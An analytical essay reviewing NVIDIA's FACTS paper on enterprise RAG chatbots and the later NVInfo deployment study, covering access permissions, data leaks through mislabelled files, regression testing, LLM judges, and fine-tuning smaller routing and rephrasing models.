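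Searching everything and removing the forbidden chunks just before the LLM receives them would also be safe, but this lowers recall, the share of relevant chunks that the search finds. Suppose an employee is allowed to read five relevant chunks, but the database returns only two of them, along with eight forbidden chunks. Removing the forbidden chunks leaves two of the five relevant ones, so recall is 40%. A search limited to permitted chunks from the start would have had room for all five.

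Developers can compensate by fetching more chunks. If the employee is allowed to read a fifth of them, the system must fetch about 50 to keep ten. But that share varies with the employee and the question, and it will be lowest on sensitive subjects, so no fixed number is always enough.

Akkiraju and colleagues don't say whether NVInfo's database applies permissions before or after ranking, or how quickly it picks up changes to them. If an employee leaves a project on Monday and the index doesn't copy the new permissions until Friday, the chatbot could show that employee the project's confidential files for four days.

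### Files that were open all along

Enforcing permissions doesn't protect a document if the permissions are wrong. Someone may have mistakenly shared a salary spreadsheet with the whole company years ago. It did little harm while nobody knew where to look, but a chatbot that searches by meaning could find it for anyone who asks about pay. The FACTS paper counts this among the "derivative risks" of generative AI, along with the risk that employees misread an answer given without the context of its source.

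NVIDIA responded with a company-wide project to classify documents by sensitivity and keep the sensitive ones out of its chatbots. NVInfo also filtered out sensitive data during retrieval and had separate guardrails for it. Even an accurate classifier could miss many documents at this scale. If 1% of NVInfo's 500 million documents were sensitive and the classifier caught 99% of those, 50,000 sensitive documents would remain searchable. The paper doesn't report how accurate the classification was.

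Exclusion can also fail when the labels are right, as it did with Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat, an assistant that can search a company's emails and files. Companies could label emails as confidential and set a policy to stop Copilot from processing them. But according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026), a coding error let Copilot use labelled emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers first reported the problem on 21 January 2026, and Microsoft issued an advisory on 3 February.

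The damage seems to have been limited. UNB's *Microsoft admits Copilot error exposed some confidential emails* reports Microsoft's statement that nobody saw information they weren't already authorised to see. The ACLs evidently still worked when the labels failed, which is a good argument for having both.

That case involved a software fault. Leaks from loose permissions are harder to document because the assistant is working as designed. A viral TikTok video about Copilot leaking layoff plans was a joke, but John (2026) reports in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* that security experts take the risk seriously because employees often have permission to see so much.

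The FACTS paper advises companies to sort out their data governance before deployment, but many apparently don't. Poireault (2026), in *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools*, reports a survey in which only 43% of organisations with AI agents in Microsoft 365 had completed a permission review. Palmer (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*, covers another survey, in which two thirds had delayed or cancelled Copilot for fear of exposing confidential data. Both surveys come from companies that sell software for managing Microsoft 365 and stand to gain if the problem looks large.

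### Testing the answers

Akkiraju and colleagues tell developers to expect long test cycles, because people have to check the answers. Developers first need a ground-truth set, a collection of questions with known correct answers that represents what employees will ask. They also have to keep it up to date, because if a parking rule changes and the set still has the old answer, a chatbot that gives the new one will be marked wrong.

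The paper recommends a full regression test after every change to a prompt, which means rerunning the whole set of questions, not only those the change was meant to fix. For example, an instruction to keep answers short might improve most replies but remove the condition about permits from the answer on parking.

The team was preparing security test sets with NVIDIA's internal red teams, who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses. A useful set would include the same question asked from accounts with different permissions. The team had also begun collecting user feedback but had not yet built a way to train models on it. The FACTS paper doesn't report how large any of these test sets were or how often the chatbots failed.

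Human grading is slow, so many developers use an LLM as a judge. The paper accepts this as a supplement but warns of a "self-fulfilling prophecy", in which the judge reinforces its own biases. For example, an LLM might invent a company requirement for overnight permits because it seems plausible, and a similar LLM might then mark the answer correct. The team still used LLM judges, both through Ragas, the tool that evaluates Scout, and on NVInfo in 2025.

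The reliability of such judges depends on the setup. Joren and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro judge whether a text was sufficient in 115 cases, then compared its verdicts with human labels. The model agreed with 93% of the labels when its prompt included a worked example and 87% when it didn't, a difference of about seven cases. Human graders sometimes disagree too. When Magesh and colleagues had a second person grade 48 of the legal answers, the two grades matched 85.4% of the time.

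Disagreement between automatic graders may be the bigger problem. In the *EGT-KG* study of scientific questions, reranking improved the scores given by one LLM judge and slightly lowered those given by another. Das and colleagues' results also contain an inconsistency. Their strict measure counts only claims that the evidence contradicts, while their broad measure also counts unsupported claims, so the strict rate should never be higher. Yet for GPT-5 with keyword search on the civil code, the strict rate is 16.6% and the broad rate is 8.3%. The same answers must have been split up or labelled differently for the two measures, and Das and colleagues leave expert-reviewed labels to future work.

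This supports the FACTS team's caution, but it doesn't show the particular bias they warn about. *Current state of LLM Risks and AI Guardrails* (2024) points to earlier evidence that models favour their own outputs, and notes that this bias could also affect NeMo Guardrails. It therefore makes sense to use a judge from a different family than the model that wrote the answers. People should also regrade a random sample of the answers it judged, including those it passed, because any hallucinations it missed will be among them.

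## How was the paper received, and what happened when NVInfo was put into use?

Synced, a news site about AI research, covered the FACTS paper in July 2024, the month it appeared. Its article, *Mastering Enterprise Chatbots*, said empirical results showed NVIDIA's chatbots to be "effective, secure, and cost-efficient". Akkiraju and colleagues use the same three adjectives in their introduction, but to describe the kind of chatbot they were trying to build. Their results don't support Synced's claim, because the one comparison they report covers answer quality and response time, with no results from security tests and no cost per answer.

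Researchers have cited the paper for narrower points, and not always accurately. In *RAG Without the Lag*, Romero Lauro, Shankar and colleagues (2025) present Raggy, a tool that lets developers change part of a RAG pipeline and immediately see the effect on an answer. Without such a tool, trying a new chunk size means splitting and indexing every document again, which they say "can take hours", citing the FACTS paper. But the FACTS paper only describes a search for the best chunk size and doesn't mention how long re-indexing takes.

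The claim is still plausible, and Romero Lauro and colleagues have better evidence for it in their own interviews. The delay had kept all six practitioners they interviewed from changing the chunk size while developing a pipeline. They also cite the FACTS paper and two others when they say that labelled data is scarce and users' questions are unpredictable. That citation is fairer, since NVIDIA's team was still collecting human-labelled data to retrain Scout's embedding model.

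When 12 engineers tried Raggy, they consistently checked retrieval before the LLM, even when the output looked like a reasoning error. This shows that experienced developers share the FACTS team's assumption that retrieval should come first, but it doesn't show that the assumption is right.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *RAGVA*, mention the FACTS paper only in passing, as an example of a chatbot in use. They worked with Transurban, a toll-road operator that replaced its menu-based customer assistant with a RAG system. They write that little research gives practitioners actionable guidance on building such assistants, although the FACTS paper set out to provide it. Even so, Transurban's engineers did much of what the FACTS paper recommends, including splitting documents along their existing structure and tagging them with metadata such as content type and keywords.

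In *RAGOps*, Xu, Weytjens and colleagues (2025) introduce a framework of the same name for running RAG systems. Akkiraju and colleagues had already used the name for monitoring such systems, but the FACTS paper isn't among the 35 references in *RAGOps*. Three papers are too few to measure the FACTS paper's influence, and none set out to test its recommendations. NVIDIA itself produced a much closer follow-up.

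### NVInfo in daily use

In October 2025, Shukla and colleagues reported on NVInfo's first three months after release. The chatbot was open to more than 30,000 employees, and about 800 of them (under 3%) used it each week, asking roughly 2,000 different questions. The weekly figure doesn't show how many employees ever tried it, and most people probably don't have a question about company policy every week.

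NVInfo had by then become a switchboard of the kind the FACTS paper described. An LLM called the router read each question and passed it to one of seven "experts":

- financial information
- IT help and HR benefits
- SharePoint, for intranet pages
- holiday calendars
- cafeteria menus
- people and reporting lines
- company policies

Shukla and colleagues call this a mixture of experts, a term that more often refers to parts of a single neural network. The first two experts cover the same subjects as Scout and NVHelp, though the authors don't say whether they are the same bots. None of the seven is for Slack, Google Drive, Confluence or Jira, all of which NVInfo drew on in 2024. The authors also don't give a document count, so the chatbot that 30,000 employees could use may have searched far fewer than the 500 million documents in the original plan, which would be easier.

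NVInfo took about 12 seconds on average to answer a question. The team kept a test set of around 300 questions with known answers and expected citations, much as the FACTS paper had advised, and an LLM judge gave NVInfo's answers an average of 4.2 out of 5 for correctness. The team doesn't report the spread of scores, so this average could mean that nearly every answer was good but slightly incomplete, or that 80% of the answers scored 5 and the other 20% scored 1.

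Employees could also rate answers, and the team collected 729 thumbs-up and 495 thumbs-down ratings. At 2,000 questions a week, employees would ask about 26,000 in three months, so fewer than one in twenty answers received a rating. Shukla and colleagues say users are more likely to rate answers they dislike. If so, the share of bad answers would be lower than the 40% of ratings that were negative, but there is no way to tell by how much.

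### Where the complaints came from

In 2024 the team had no system for learning from feedback. The 2025 paper describes one, called a data flywheel. Complaints reveal faults, the faults become training data, and the retrained parts should then produce fewer complaints. The flywheel's four steps (monitor, analyse, plan, execute) come from a scheme IBM proposed for software that manages itself.

For each answer, NVInfo logs the original question, the rephrased version, the chosen expert, the search results, the prompts and the time each component took. Akkiraju and colleagues had recommended keeping a similar record to find which stage caused a bad answer. Company privacy policies restricted the storage of complete question-and-answer pairs, and the team had to remove personal information from the rest of the logs.

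One complaint was about the question "How many vacation days does NVIDIA Canada have?" The router sent it to the holiday expert, which has calendars of public holidays, but the answer was in the company's vacation policy. NVInfo replied that it didn't have enough information. This failure was fairly benign, since the employee knew to look elsewhere. Improving the policy expert's search could not have fixed it, because the question never went there.

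Another employee asked about the role of the "RESS planning team". RESS stands for Real Estate & Site Services, but the LLM that rephrases questions changed the name to "Resource Planning team", and the search found nothing useful. In a third case, someone in the Netherlands asked when pay day was, and the LLM rewrote the question as a search for American pay dates. These cases show that query rephrasal, which the FACTS paper ranks among the four most important stages, can also distort a clear question.

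Routing and rephrasal errors accounted for few of the 495 complaints. Shukla and colleagues attribute 26 (5.25%) to routing and an estimated 16 (3.2%) to rephrasal. They label the remaining 453 (91.5%) "other".

Even the two small figures are doubtful. The authors give the number of routing errors as 26 in one place and 32 in another. They found 10 rephrasal errors in the 250 complaints they reviewed, which is 4%, not the reported 3.2%. That review also focused on questions to the SharePoint expert, so its error rate may not apply to the other six experts.

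The "other" category is a bigger problem. The authors list five more ways the system can fail, including poor retrieval, bad reranking and hallucination, but give no count for any of them. Some complaints may not have involved a faulty stage, since an employee might dislike a correct answer about the vacation policy or ask about something no document covers.

In the introduction, the authors nevertheless call routing and rephrasal the "two dominant sources of failure", which can't be right if they explain less than a tenth of the complaints. The team probably fixed them first because those faults were easy to identify and turn into training examples. That's a reasonable way to start, but the authors sensibly conclude in their discussion that retrieval, ranking and answer generation need further work.

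### A smaller router

The original router was Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Choosing among seven experts is a simple task for a model that large, so the team fine-tuned smaller Llama models using LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

| Router model | Accuracy | Time per question |
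|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B (original) | 96% | 0.26 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no tuning | 14% | 0.08 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompt-tuning | 86% | 0.08 s |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuning | 96% | 0.08 s |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fine-tuning | 94% | not reported |
| Llama 3.2 1B, fine-tuning | 94% | not reported |

Before tuning, the 8B model scored 14%, which is what random guessing among seven experts would score. A model that size should be able to do better on questions about cafeteria menus, so it may have misunderstood the instructions or the list of experts. Prompt-tuning, which doesn't change the model's own weights, raised the score to 86%, and fine-tuning raised it to 96%.

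The 1B model is about one-seventieth the size of the original but may route questions nearly as well. The team tested on about 274 examples, 40% of the 685 left after removing duplicates, so a gap of two percentage points is only five or six questions.

A more serious concern is that the 70B model's 96% accuracy may only be the share of labels that the model itself supplied. The data consisted of 729 "original" examples and 32 corrected ones. There were also 729 thumbs-up ratings, so the original labels are probably the choices that the 70B model made as the old router, on questions where users liked the answer. In that case, it would agree with all 729 of those labels and disagree with the 32 corrections, giving an accuracy of 729/761, or the reported 96%.

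If this is what happened, a small model could also score 96% by copying the old router perfectly, mistakes included. The fine-tuned model evidently corrected at least one of those mistakes, because it now sends the Canadian vacation question to the policy expert. But the team had already studied that question, and it may have been in the training data. Accuracy on the corrected examples alone would be more convincing evidence. About 13 of the 32 would have been in the test set, which is too few for a precise figure but enough to show whether the model had learned anything from the complaints.

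### Teaching a model to rephrase

The team had even less data for rephrasal. They chose four of the ten errors they had found and corrected them by hand. They gave these and pages from SharePoint to Llama 3.1 405B, a much larger model, and had it write about 5,000 new examples of questions and good rephrasings. They fine-tuned the 8B model on 80% of these examples and kept 10% for the final test.

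The fine-tuned model scored 77.5%, against 73.8% for the original 70B model, and its average time fell from 1.9 to 1.1 seconds. The difference in accuracy is about 18 of the 500 test questions, which could be due to chance. The comparison also favours the small model, because the 405B model wrote both the test examples and the thousands of examples the small model trained on, from the same instructions. The 70B model had not trained on them, so some of the small model's advantage may come from having learned the 405B model's style. There are usually several good ways to rephrase a question, and the authors don't explain how they decided which versions were correct.

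The repaired RESS question shows more clearly what the model learned. The model now searches for "NVIDIA RESS planning team role" without expanding the abbreviation. It may still be unable to expand RESS correctly, but it doesn't need to if the search can match the abbreviation in the documents. Shukla and colleagues describe their retrieval system as highly sensitive to keywords, so keeping the abbreviation is probably safer than guessing what it stands for.

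If the steps run one after the other, the two changes together would cut an employee's 12-second wait by about one second. Shukla and colleagues report no new figures for total response time, correctness or thumbs-down ratings. They say that smaller models reduce infrastructure costs, which is very likely true, but don't say how much NVIDIA saved.

### The judge's false alarms

To find routing errors without reading every complaint, the team used an LLM to judge whether each question had gone to a suitable expert. Only 32 of the 140 cases it flagged (about 23%) were real errors.

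Shukla and colleagues call this an excellent result and write that the judge detected routing errors "at a rate of 77%". They don't show how they got this figure, but it matches the share of flags that were wrong, so they may have mixed up the two percentages.

A more charitable explanation is that the judge checked all 495 complaints and missed about six real errors, which would make 77% of its verdicts correct. That would still be a poor score, because routing errors are so rare that a judge that never flagged anything would have been right about 92% of the time.

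The judge's prompt, which the paper prints in full, may explain some of the false alarms. Its worked examples name only four of the seven experts. One example assigns "Who is John Smith?" to IT and HR benefits or company policies, even though NVInfo has an expert on people. A judge following that example could flag a question that had gone to the right expert.

The LLM judge was still useful as a first filter because it left the team 140 cases to read instead of 495. But people had to find the 32 real errors among them, which supports the FACTS paper's caution about LLM judges. If the team had trained the router on all 140 flagged cases, most of those examples would have taught it to make mistakes.

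### How the 2024 advice held up

The routing design did fairly well in the study. The team traced only about one complaint in twenty to misrouting. Most users never rated their answers, so this isn't the error rate for all questions, but a router that often failed would probably have caused more complaints.

The results also support using small, tuned models for narrow tasks, even allowing for the doubts about the 96%. They are less relevant to the FACTS paper's comparison of GPT-4 and open models, which concerned complete answers. Picking an expert from a list of seven is much easier than writing an accurate answer from several documents, and the authors don't name the LLM that writes NVInfo's answers.

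Tracing errors by stage worked where the team tried it. Employees got no answer to either the Canadian question or the RESS question, but one required a change to the router and the other a change to the rephrasal step. Without the logs, developers might have spent weeks trying to fix both by improving the search.

Much of the other advice remains untested. The study doesn't compare hybrid search with vector search, or measure the effect of reranking, chunking or metadata. It also doesn't report how quickly NVInfo picks up changed documents, or whether employees ever saw anything they weren't allowed to read. A company considering a similar chatbot may care more about those last two questions than about a faster router.

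### From chatbots to agents

Akkiraju's more recent public statements are mostly about agents. According to NVIDIA's summary of an interview on its AI Podcast, Akkiraju said that AI took about 30 years to move from perception, such as recognising images or speech, to generating content, and only two more to reach agents. Akkiraju advised developers to treat AI "like a new layer in the development stack" and predicted that agents would need more sophisticated ways to manage memory and context.

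NVIDIA has kept the idea of a shared platform. The Female Quotient's *Rama Akkiraju*, a short profile, describes an agent platform that gives the company's teams common infrastructure, models and guardrails, so that they don't each have to assemble their own. NVBot did much the same for chatbots. Akkiraju also rejects the idea that AI is a magic button that replaces human judgment, and suggests that people start by automating one repetitive daily task.

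Sidney Knowles, an engineer who co-wrote both the FACTS paper and the 2025 study, now works on the intranet chatbot and on a personal assistant that uses agents, according to an NVIDIA profile. Other groups at NVIDIA can connect their own agents and workflows to the assistant. Knowles describes the aim as providing the basic building blocks and then getting "out of the way as fast as possible".

The profile also says that the intranet project became a test of data flywheel methods that NVIDIA offers customers through its NeMo platform. The 2025 study used NeMo tools throughout and praises them, so it also serves as advertising for them. Neither the profile nor the interview summary says how many employees use the new assistant or how often it completes a task correctly.
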